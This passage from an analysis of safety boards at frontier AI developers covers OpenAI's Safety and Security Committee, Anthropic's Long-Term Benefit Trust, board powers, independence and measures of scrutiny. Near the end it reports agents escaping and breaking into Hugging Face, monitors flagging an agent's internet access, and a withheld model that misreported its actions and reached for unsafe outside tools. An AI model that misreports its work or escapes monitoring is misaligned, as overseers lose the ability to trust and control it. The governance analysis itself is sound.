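Brockman resigned the same day. Investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By the following Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and he regained his seat the next March.

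Money may explain part of the employees' reaction. The company was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Some may have signed because they were loyal to Altman, distrusted a board that wouldn't explain itself, or saw that nearly everyone around them had signed.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority is useful here, although lack of information was only part of the directors' difficulty. Formal authority gives a board little control if staff can leave for another employer within a week. The directors could make the decision, but they couldn't run the company if most of its staff left, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made that threat believable.

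The same weakness could undermine a board's lesser powers, because executives who know that directors can't fire them have less reason to obey an order to delay a release. But a delay is much less disruptive than a firing. Employees keep their jobs and their chief executive, investors lose a few weeks, and a rival has little opportunity to hire the whole staff. Directors can also point to a specific fault in a model, which is easier to explain than a general loss of trust. Kolter's account of two delays that met no resistance fits the view that delays are easier to enforce than firings, though two cases can't establish it.

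The case is therefore better evidence about dismissing a popular founder without warning than about a board's powers in general. The directors might have succeeded if they had prepared a successor, told Microsoft beforehand and published their reasons. They might equally have failed more slowly, since preparation would have given Altman's supporters time to organise. Either way, a safety board that may need to refuse a major release should get the evidence in writing and decide who will explain the refusal to employees before it announces anything.

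The foundation's board now appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation, who oversee its chief executive. This power belongs to the foundation's full board, so the SSC's members can't use it without persuading other directors. At the time of the restructuring, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so having to act through that board was less of an obstacle than it appears from the formal structure.

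### Approval or reversal

Directors can control a decision by requiring their approval beforehand or by keeping a right to reverse it later. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on reversal, while California's memorandum points towards approval. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement in which the agent can act without permission but the principal can step in afterwards. They show that, because stepping in does some damage itself, the principal will correct only mistakes that would do more.

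Suppose a company makes 100 decisions and its directors discover flaws in ten. Five of the flaws would each do 20 points of harm and the other five would each do 50. Reversing a decision after launch does 30 points of harm through broken contracts and lost trust. The directors leave the five smaller flaws alone, which does 100 points of harm, and reverse the other five decisions, which does 150. The total harm is 250 points.

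If directors must approve decisions first, they can fix all ten flaws before launch, but all 100 decisions have to wait. If waiting loses two points per decision, the total loss is 200 points and approval is slightly better than reversal. At three points per decision, the loss is 300 and reversal is better.

This comparison changes if the harm can't be undone. If one of the serious flaws would do 500 points of damage before anyone noticed, a right to reverse the decision would come too late, and requiring approval would be worthwhile even at a loss of several points per decision. A company can withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but it can't undo an attack that somebody has already used the model to carry out. Once the company has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the model because anyone may have copied them.

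An approval requirement gives executives a stronger reason to inform directors, but it doesn't make directors competent to judge what they hear. A board that understands only 20% of proposals will approve most of the others on trust, and its approval may make those releases look safer than they are. Executives may also feel less responsible for a risk once directors have formally accepted it. If directors instead have a right to reverse decisions, the executives who made the original decision remain responsible for it.

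Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a decision has to be made, the less the person in charge investigates and the more likely she is to approve the proposal. If she trusts the person proposing it enough, she doesn't investigate at all. Directors who had only two days to review a proposal would therefore usually approve it with little investigation. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that executives may have a reason to submit a plan late if the board would dislike it. Late proposals should therefore get more scrutiny, although directors will have less time for it.

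Delay can also be dangerous. Security staff may need to replace a faulty safeguard within hours, and people can't use a model that would help them defend their computers until the board meets to approve it. Requiring approval for such changes would make the company less safe.

These objections are good reasons to limit prior approval to a few decisions, but not to abandon it. It is most useful for the first release of a model at a new danger level, the publication of weights, and changes to the safety framework. These decisions are rare, and they are either hard to undo or likely to affect many later ones. Directors could leave minor updates to executives but keep the right to reverse them. As with automatic triggers, the company should use factual criteria to define these categories, so that executives can't pass off a major release as a minor one.

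A company could let any senior safety employee stop training or internal use at once but require the board's approval to resume after a serious incident. Directors would then decide after the immediate danger had passed, with time to read an investigation and question whoever wrote it. OpenAI's 11-day pause would have allowed enough time for that. The main risk is that staff would hesitate to stop work if they knew that only directors could restart it, so the rule should let staff resume without approval after a false alarm and report it to the board afterwards.

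## Independence, expertise and time

A board's power to stop a release does little good if its directors depend on the people who want the release, or lack the expertise or time to understand the evidence. Making a board more independent can easily make it less expert, and vice versa, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them.

### Independent of whom?

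A director is independent of management if executives neither employ them nor control their career. A director is independent of investors if no investor chose them or expects them to look after its interests. A director is independent of the company's commercial success if they don't gain personally when it sells more or its shares rise.

People are often independent in one way but not in others. Sam Altman told US senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so a successful launch would not directly have made him richer, but as chief executive he led its management. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, doesn't work for Anthropic, but she holds the board seat that preferred shareholders elect. When US stock exchanges test whether a director is independent, they mainly look for ties to management, so a director can pass while owning a large number of the company's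 shares.

If a safety director owns $2 million of shares and a month's delay would cut the share price by 3%, a director who votes for the delay stands to lose $60,000. Owning shares also gives directors a reason to fear a disaster, but only to the extent that the company would have to pay for it. If criminals use a model to attack thousands of other organisations, most of the harm falls on people who own none of the developer's shares.

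### The membership of OpenAI's committee

When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company. They were Altman and five employees, three of whom ran the preparedness, safety systems and alignment work that the committee was about to review. The other three were outside directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. This first group probably had more technical knowledge and less independence than the committee has had at any time since.

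Paul Nakasone, a retired general and cybersecurity specialist, joined in June. In September OpenAI announced a committee of Nakasone, D'Angelo, Seligman and a new chair, Zico Kolter. It no longer included Altman, Taylor or the five employees. OpenAI called the new committee independent, but Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned this because all four members also sat on the company's main board. Kolter, who had joined that board only a month earlier, was the only AI researcher among them.

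A director who approves a sales forecast in one meeting may be reluctant to hold back the product in the next. But the same director will know which launch dates the company has promised, even if executives leave them out of a safety paper. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general keeps some of that benefit while reducing the conflict of interest, because Kolter sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

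Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September 2026, has the same arrangement. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear about launch plans without having to approve them. He published his reasons for joining on 9 September, six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective.

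Christiano did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

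He has more ties to the field than any other member except perhaps Kolter. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement whether he still has a financial interest in the company. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models.

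A footnote to the announcement commits Christiano to recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The footnote refers to his government job, so it doesn't seem to limit his work on the SSC. The recusal means the government can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators to test any company's models.

Someone who publishes those estimates hardly seems beholden to the company. But if his pessimism leads him to expect the most dangerous decisions next year, he may let a smaller risk through this year to keep the executives' goodwill. It could also lead him to resign and explain why, which would embarrass OpenAI more than a less well-known director's resignation would.

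### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to make its directors more independent by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no share in the company's profits, elect some of them. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let them elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust elects four.

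Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when one of them joined. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees in October 2026. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. A fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

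Cuéllar may have been an entirely independent trustee. But if trustees can move into senior jobs at the company, those who want one have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A waiting period of two or three years would remove most of that incentive.

The Trust can remove the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to rely on those directors to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can stop company decisions, but the company's certificate of incorporation seems to give it a weaker power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post, loops (2026) found that the certificate gives the Trust a right to advance notice of certain actions, such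 as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust could presumably then ask its directors to block them.

When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. The Trust lost that majority in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned, and it had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three Trust directors, Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, and three directors elected by shareholders. As loops pointed out, the chief executive normally breaks a tie, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split along those lines. The Trust's directors don't have to vote together, and the Trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but for more than four months it had less power than its formal rights suggested.

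As Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They can therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the Trust doesn't control. Outside investors will have little influence over the board, but several of the founders are executives, so Anthropic's directors are much more independent of investors than of management.

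Critics have doubted the Trust's power from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In 2026, loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's registration statement for its share sale and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

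Anthropic has described the Trust as an experiment, which is a fair reason to keep some way of correcting it. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company's filing includes a defense of its provisions for the possible disappearance of the Class T stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". An override that required the founders and most employees would also be conspicuous, and the trustees could resign in protest. These arguments help little if the founders and the Trust disagree about an imminent release.

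Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety. Anthropic (2026) says it chooses trustees for their expertise across many areas. The trustees' main task is to pick directors, so their ability to judge people may matter more than their ability to interpret a test of a model's hacking skills.

Technical knowledge matters more on the board's safety and risk committee, which is Anthropic's safety board. The Standard reported that its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how regulators test companies' safety claims. Neither man is an AI researcher. If either had a conflict of interest, the committee would also have only one member left.

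### Do independent or expert directors do better?

Most research on board independence measures profits or share prices, because they are easier to measure than avoided disasters. It gives little support to the idea that independence alone improves a board. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, 2002) compared the boards of more than 900 large American companies with their later results. Companies with poor profits tended to appoint more independent directors, but there was no evidence that this helped.

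Comparisons of this kind can mislead, since struggling companies may choose different boards from successful ones. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) avoided part of this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* by using US rules from the early 2000s that forced some companies to appoint more outside directors. They estimated how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, partly from how many financial analysts followed it and how much those analysts' forecasts differed. Outside directors improved results at companies that were easy to understand and worsened them at companies that were hard to understand.

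A frontier AI developer is surely among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand. Independent directors there may do badly unless the company also makes its evidence easier to get and follow, for instance by using the auditors and outside assessors described earlier. The study doesn't show that such directors would make a model less safe. An outsider might lower profits by insisting on another month of tests, and a safety board might count that as a success.

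Experts can bring their own industry's interests with them. Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008) found in *Financial Expertise of Directors* that American companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards, but the extra money went mainly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Banks could lend to these companies safely, but the companies had little use for the money.

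Knowledge doesn't necessarily make directors cautious either. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007–08 and did worse during it. The experts may have caused this, or they may have chosen banks that were already taking more risk. Either way, an AI company can't assume that a former researcher on its board will want stronger safeguards.

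These results support a mixed committee. A few members should be able to question an evaluator about a test, and others should never have worked in the industry and be unlikely to do so later. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board can also include advisers who don't vote. An expert with a conflict of interest could then explain a result without deciding what to do about it. But members who can't check the explanation may follow it anyway, which would give the expert the real authority that Aghion and Tirole described.

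### How much could part-time directors read?

In August and September 2026 OpenAI announced at least 11 decisions that a safety board might reasonably have wanted to examine:

- three about Astra: to pause internal work that lacked the new safeguards, to classify the model as Critical, and to release it
- three about training: to pause some of it for two weeks, to restart the largest run, and to stop again after the incident of 20 September
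- one to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra
- four about rules: to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, to adopt principles for outside assessors, to issue guidelines on training safety cases, and to sign the White House Accord.

That is one every five or six days. The period was unusually busy because it followed the Hugging Face attack, so the rate isn't a guide to a normal year. But the count leaves out everything OpenAI didn't announce, and nobody outside the company knows how many of these decisions the SSC considered.

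The table shows how many hours a director would have needed, assuming three minutes to read each page of technical material and an hour to discuss each decision. The middle row uses 61 pages, the length of the report METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI on its monitoring. The other two lengths are guesses. The last column covers the week from 28 August to 3 September, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run, classified Astra as Critical and released it.

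| Papers for each decision | Average hours a week | Hours in the busiest week |
|---|---|---|
| 5-page summary | 1.6 | 4 |
| 61-page report | 5 | 12 |
| 300 pages, with raw results | 20 | 48 |

Schuett and colleagues describe three levels of commitment for members of a company's ethics board: one or two hours a week, half-time (15 to 20 hours a week), and full-time. They found no existing outside board that seemed to require full-time work. A director working two hours a week could have read little beyond the summaries. A half-time director could have read every report and most of the raw results over the two months, but would have had to skip most of the raw results in the busiest week.

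Average hours also don't show whether directors can free up the time when it is needed. Narasimhan runs a drug company and Kolter teaches at a university, and neither can easily find 12 extra hours in the week that a model is ready. A director who is already busy when a release comes up has good reason to trust the summary.

Research on directors who serve on several boards suggests that extra time helps. In *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, Roie Hauser (2018) studied directors who lost a seat elsewhere when a merger abolished that company's board. The companies where they still served became more profitable, and the directors became more likely to join committees there. Since the mergers happened at other companies, the directors are unlikely to have given up those seats because their remaining company was doing well.

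### Staff, budgets and paid time

Directors don't have to do all the reading themselves. Reading 300 pages for each of the 11 decisions would take about 165 hours, roughly half of what one full-time employee works in the two months. A staff of two or three could read everything, check some of the claims against raw results, and send directors a few pages on what the executives' paper had left out. The staff's salaries would be a very small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

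The committee should hire its own staff and set their pay. Staff on loan from the company, which the OpenAI Foundation's agreement allows, may expect to return to the managers whose work they have criticised. A permanent staff creates a milder version of the drafting problem, because directors will come to rely on its summaries as they once relied on the executives'. Directors can guard against this by reading the original papers in full for one decision every few months.

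A committee with its own budget can get advice that the staff can't provide. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives the audit committee of a listed US company the right to hire its own advisers, and the company must pay them what the committee thinks appropriate. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its audit committee will have that right for its work on the company's accounts. The law doesn't give safety committees a similar right, but a company could use the same wording in its safety committee's charter.

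Without a fixed budget, the committee has to ask executives for money when it wants to question their proposal. Agreeing the sum a year ahead would be better, with an automatic increase if the company adds a major release or has a serious incident. Executives could reasonably ask for the total to be published, so that a committee that spends heavily on consultants has to account for it.

Companies have paid ethics board members very different amounts. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon, a maker of police equipment, paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which came to $15,000 with two meetings a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, who rule on disputed posts part-time, reportedly earn six figures.

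Low pay makes it easier for board members to leave. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's board resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. But few people can give up half their working week for $15,000, so a company that pays this little will mostly get directors who are rich or retired, or who treat the work as a sideline.

Higher pay buys more of directors' time but gives them more to lose. A company can reduce this problem by paying in cash instead of shares and appointing directors for a single fixed term, so that they don't have to please executives to be reappointed. Schuett and colleagues also argue that a board should not be able to remove members because of the substance of their decisions. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which is short for people who may have to oppose the company, although the other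 trustees decide whether they stay.

A company could avoid paying every director for half the week by making the chair's job full-time, asking one technical member for two or three days, and expecting the rest to read the main reports and attend meetings. Good candidates for the chair would be scarce, because anyone qualified could probably earn far more by working for an AI company. They would also have to give up such work for some time after leaving the chair if the company wanted outsiders to believe they were independent.

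## Telling scrutiny from rubber-stamping

A 100% approval rate doesn't by itself show that a safety board is rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without scrutiny that could have changed them. A board with expert members, its own staff and plenty of time may still approve every proposal it gets. Critics would probably call this rubber-stamping, but executives may have fixed or dropped their weak proposals before the vote because they expected the board to refuse them.

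### Two boards that approve everything

Suppose two safety boards each voted on 20 proposals last year and approved all 20.

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that executives began to prepare | 20 | 26 |
| Withdrawn before the vote | 0 | 6 |
| Returned for more evidence, then approved | 0 | 5 |
| Approved with stronger safeguards than executives had proposed | 0 | 4 |
| Votes with a dissenting director | 0 | 2 |
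| Usual time between final papers and vote | 1 day | 12 days |

Board B looks much stricter, and probably is. Still, Board A may have refused several bad proposals a few years ago, and its executives may have learned to fix plans before writing anything down.

Suppose eight of the 20 plans start out with a serious flaw that executives know about. If executives send a flawed plan to the board as it stands and the board approves it, they gain 10 points compared with fixing it first, because they save weeks of work. If the board refuses it, they lose 40. When the board has a chance *r* of catching the flaw and refusing the plan, executives can expect to gain

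10(1 − *r*) − 40*r* = 10 − 50*r*,

which is more than zero only if *r* is below 20%.

| Chance that the board catches a flaw | What executives do | Average approvals out of 20 | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Send all eight unchanged | 20 | 8 |
| 10% | Send all eight unchanged | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| 30% | Fix all eight first | 20 | 0 |

The board that catches 10% of flaws refuses the most proposals, but it lets through almost as many flawed plans as the board that catches none. A board that catches 30% never has to refuse anything. Boards at the Chinese companies were asked to consider fewer insider deals when minority shareholders had chosen some of the directors, which is evidence that executives do anticipate refusals.

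This argument can be used to excuse any passive board, since outsiders can't observe a proposal that executives never made. It also depends on executives seeing the flaws themselves. They will miss some, and a careful board should occasionally catch one. Suppose a board considers 20 proposals a year, three of which contain a flaw that executives missed. If it catches 30% of these flaws, it has a 34% chance of finding none in a year. Over five years and 100 proposals, the chance falls to about one in 200. One year without a refusal, return or amendment is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping, but five such years should worry people.

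### What board minutes recorded

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had unusually good evidence of what directors do before they vote. Their working paper draws on uncensored minutes that recorded what each person said in 402 board and committee meetings at eleven companies.

Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand. For each decision, she noted whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal and whether any director opposed it or abstained. She also noted when directors asked for more information or took an initiative. Revising a few details of a lease counted as a minor initiative. A major one was a board's new policy on which employees should get company cars, written after it had examined the question over two meetings. Schwartz-Ziv checked her coding at least twice, but nobody else coded the minutes independently, so another reader might have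 classified some items differently.

Directors asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal on 19% of issues, and did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings. Judged by their votes alone, the boards would have looked like rubber stamps, because they rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal in only about one decision in 40, and one in 100 on business matters. Directors asked for more information on 1% of issues at one company and 21% at another.

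Two of the companies resemble the invented boards. Each asked its directors to approve an expensive early retirement plan for many employees. At one company, the chief executive gave a single figure for the cost without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, directors got a detailed breakdown of the costs and still asked who would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after discussing the answers, so both votes count as agreement with the chief executive.

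Questions don't always lead to a change, however. At two companies, directors thought the proposed annual budget was far too high. One board made the chief executive prepare a smaller one. At the other, the chief executive said he regarded the directors' intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved his budget. Counting questions and objections would make the second board look active, although its objections didn't change the budget.

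Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, in the year studied. The researchers also learned that at least two of these departures were not voluntary, though they might have looked so to outsiders. In one case, the chief executive had stopped giving the board worsening operating figures. Some directors told him that they no longer considered him right for the role. He found another job, and the public announcement thanked him for his contribution.

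Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach published a later version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2013. The sample remains a poor guide to AI developers. It covers companies in one small country, Israel, for one year each, and the government owned most of them outright. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and the researchers expected better-paid directors to be more active. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting, so the minutes leave out most of what directors said without him.

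Much of the Israeli boards' work was also routine, such as approving contracts and earlier minutes. A safety board should have fewer, more dangerous proposals to consider, so their rate of rejecting one in 40 is not a useful benchmark for it. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested a delay twice. That would be one release in ten if the committee had considered 20, or one in 40, about the same as the Israeli boards, if it had considered 80. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many releases the committee considered.

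### Three decisions at OpenAI in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and decided not to release a model it had planned to launch in October. If directors brought about any of these decisions, that would be strong evidence of scrutiny, but OpenAI's announcements don't show whether they did.

The August decisions began with tests of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on evaluations from the previous few days and experts' assessments. Directors may have heard the same evening, but they had little time to examine the evidence before OpenAI told the public.

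Eleven days later OpenAI announced the two-week pause in some of its training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI presented the changes as part of a general tightening as its models grew more capable, not just a response to the Hugging Face attack. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reported that staff strengthened network controls, monitoring and the isolation of test environments during the pause. Axios' account of the briefing mentions neither the SSC nor the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

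OpenAI gave more evidence about the September pause. Its monitors flagged an agent's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the incident three minutes later, The Tribune reported. The company then stopped frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days and resumed training on 1 October. It also tested its expanded monitoring on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It concluded that the system could have warned staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

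These figures suggest that staff can now spot an escape quickly, although OpenAI ran the simulation itself and already knew how that attack had unfolded. They don't show who decided on 1 October that the new safeguards were good enough. A safety board could have contributed most to that decision, because directors had 11 days to ask for evidence. The Tribune's report doesn't mention the SAG or the SSC either.

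Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, announced the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist at difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models. OpenAI still plans to investigate what caused the faults and to use the model as the basis for further training and later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

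None of these three reports mentions the SAG or the SSC, or gives the model's scores or the pass mark. The SSC could have refused the release. Executives could have dropped the release because they expected a refusal, in which case the committee would have determined the outcome without considering the model. Or researchers could have persuaded executives, who would then have withheld the model whatever board the company had. A count of the SSC's votes would include GPT-6.1 Astra only if directors formally refused the release.

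Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It is just as hard to tell who was responsible for this limit. The SSC may have amended the proposal by demanding it, or executives may have planned it from the start, in which case the SSC may have changed nothing.

OpenAI could clear up much of this with one sentence, like its 2024 statement about the SSC's review of o1. That would at least show whether directors had considered GPT-6.1 Astra, without revealing anything about how the model works.

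Other developers' written rules would make comparable decisions there even harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks stated no role for directors in releasing a model, so outsiders would have little reason to attribute a pause at either company to its board. Anthropic's May 2025 policy entitled directors to the papers on a model that executives had decided to proceed with, but had no equivalent rule for a model they decided to withhold.

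### What the published ratings measure

Published ratings of company frameworks assess what companies write down, so they may not show which boards are doing their job. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on each criterion, from 0% for a practice that a framework doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary description. A bare mention earns 10%, and writing that the company "may" do something earns less than writing that it "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores.

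One criterion covers oversight by a risk committee of the board. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on it, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. On a separate criterion for oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and ten companies scored zero.

OpenAI earned its 90% for the passage that gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and ask for reports. Naver earned the same score for a framework that gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee, a much stronger power. Anthropic lost marks because its framework did not designate a risk committee, even though it entitled directors to reports that OpenAI's directors had to request. The scores therefore reflect whether a company has described a committee more than how much its directors will know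 or can do.

Anthropic scored highest on governance overall with 49%, followed by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. The median was 20%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would get 75%, so most companies could improve their documents considerably by copying others. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit, which could show the SSC whether the rest of the framework works in practice.

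The researchers warn that they graded the text at face value and could not check whether companies followed it. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without an evaluation report, although its framework committed it to sharing the results. A company with good private habits and a short document would score badly. Boards A and B would get identical scores if they had identical rules. The SSC would have received the same 90% score whether it had delayed two models or none.

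Ratings are still useful for checking whether a company has weakened its promises. The researchers compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. But evidence about how directors behave has to come from the record of their decisions.

### Measures of scrutiny

A company could record how many proposals its directors amended or returned, how many proposals its executives withdrew, what evidence directors asked for, who dissented, and how long directors had to read the papers. Executives or directors who wanted to look good could distort any of these measures.

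A count of withdrawn proposals that starts with the board's agenda will miss plans that executives dropped earlier. The count could instead start when staff begin formal capability tests on a model, because they can't easily postpone those tests without delaying the launch. The record should then show at what stage executives withdrew each plan and why, since withdrawing a model because it was too expensive to run isn't evidence of the board's influence. Executives could still inflate the count by registering plans they never meant to carry out.

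Amendments are probably the easiest to fake. Executives who want to give 1,000 customers access to a risky function could ask for 10,000 and let directors cut the number. Comparing the proposal with the SAG's recommendation would expose some of these tricks by revealing terms the SAG never recommended. An outside reader could also separate major changes from minor ones, as Schwartz-Ziv did, and count only those that altered a safeguard, a required test or who gets access. They could also check whether staff had returned proposals to correct trivial errors and then reported the returns as evidence of a strict board.

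Directors can easily pad the number of questions they ask, so it would be more useful to know how many of their requests staff answered before the vote and how many led to a new test. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not establish how often directors received the information they requested, because staff often supplied it outside the meeting.

A lack of dissenting votes is weak evidence that a board is passive. In the Israeli minutes, directors in the minority often voted with the majority even though they still disagreed after the discussion. The company should therefore record objections that directors raise before the vote, along with any change that followed. Praising boards for dissent could lead directors to take turns objecting.

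The company should report how long directors had to review each proposal, counting from the day they received the final papers. It should publish the shortest review period as well as the median, because the median can hide a rushed review. If directors have 14 days for each of 19 minor updates and one day for the flagship model, the median is still 14 days.

All these numbers will vary by chance. A board that considers 20 proposals a year and returns 15% of them on average would return one or none in about 18% of years. A difference between two companies after a single year would therefore mostly reflect chance. Setting a target, such as three returned proposals a year, would encourage directors to return sound proposals.

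An auditor could test directors more directly by giving them the papers from an old release in which a serious flaw was discovered only later, and seeing whether they ask about it. Directors who remember the case would have to sit out. The others would know they were being tested and might read more carefully than usual, but a board that still missed the flaw would have a problem.

A company could safely publish most of the counts once a year, separated into training, internal use, releases and changes to the framework, without naming models or directors or describing any weakness. Kolter would not say in 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release, but he later said in court that there had been two formal delays. Knowing that number would not help anyone attack a model. If a company releases only a few models a year, readers may guess which one the board returned, so it could publish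 the figures a year late or combine several years. Publishing late would also give directors less reason to worry that returning a proposal might hurt the share price.

Someone other than the executives should check the counts against the minutes. The Israeli companies let researchers read their minutes under confidentiality agreements, and the researchers published detailed figures and examples without identifying any company. An outside auditor could do the same for a safety board, but would need the right to publish the totals without the executives' approval. SaferAI rated twelve frameworks on a related promise, to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all twelve scored zero.
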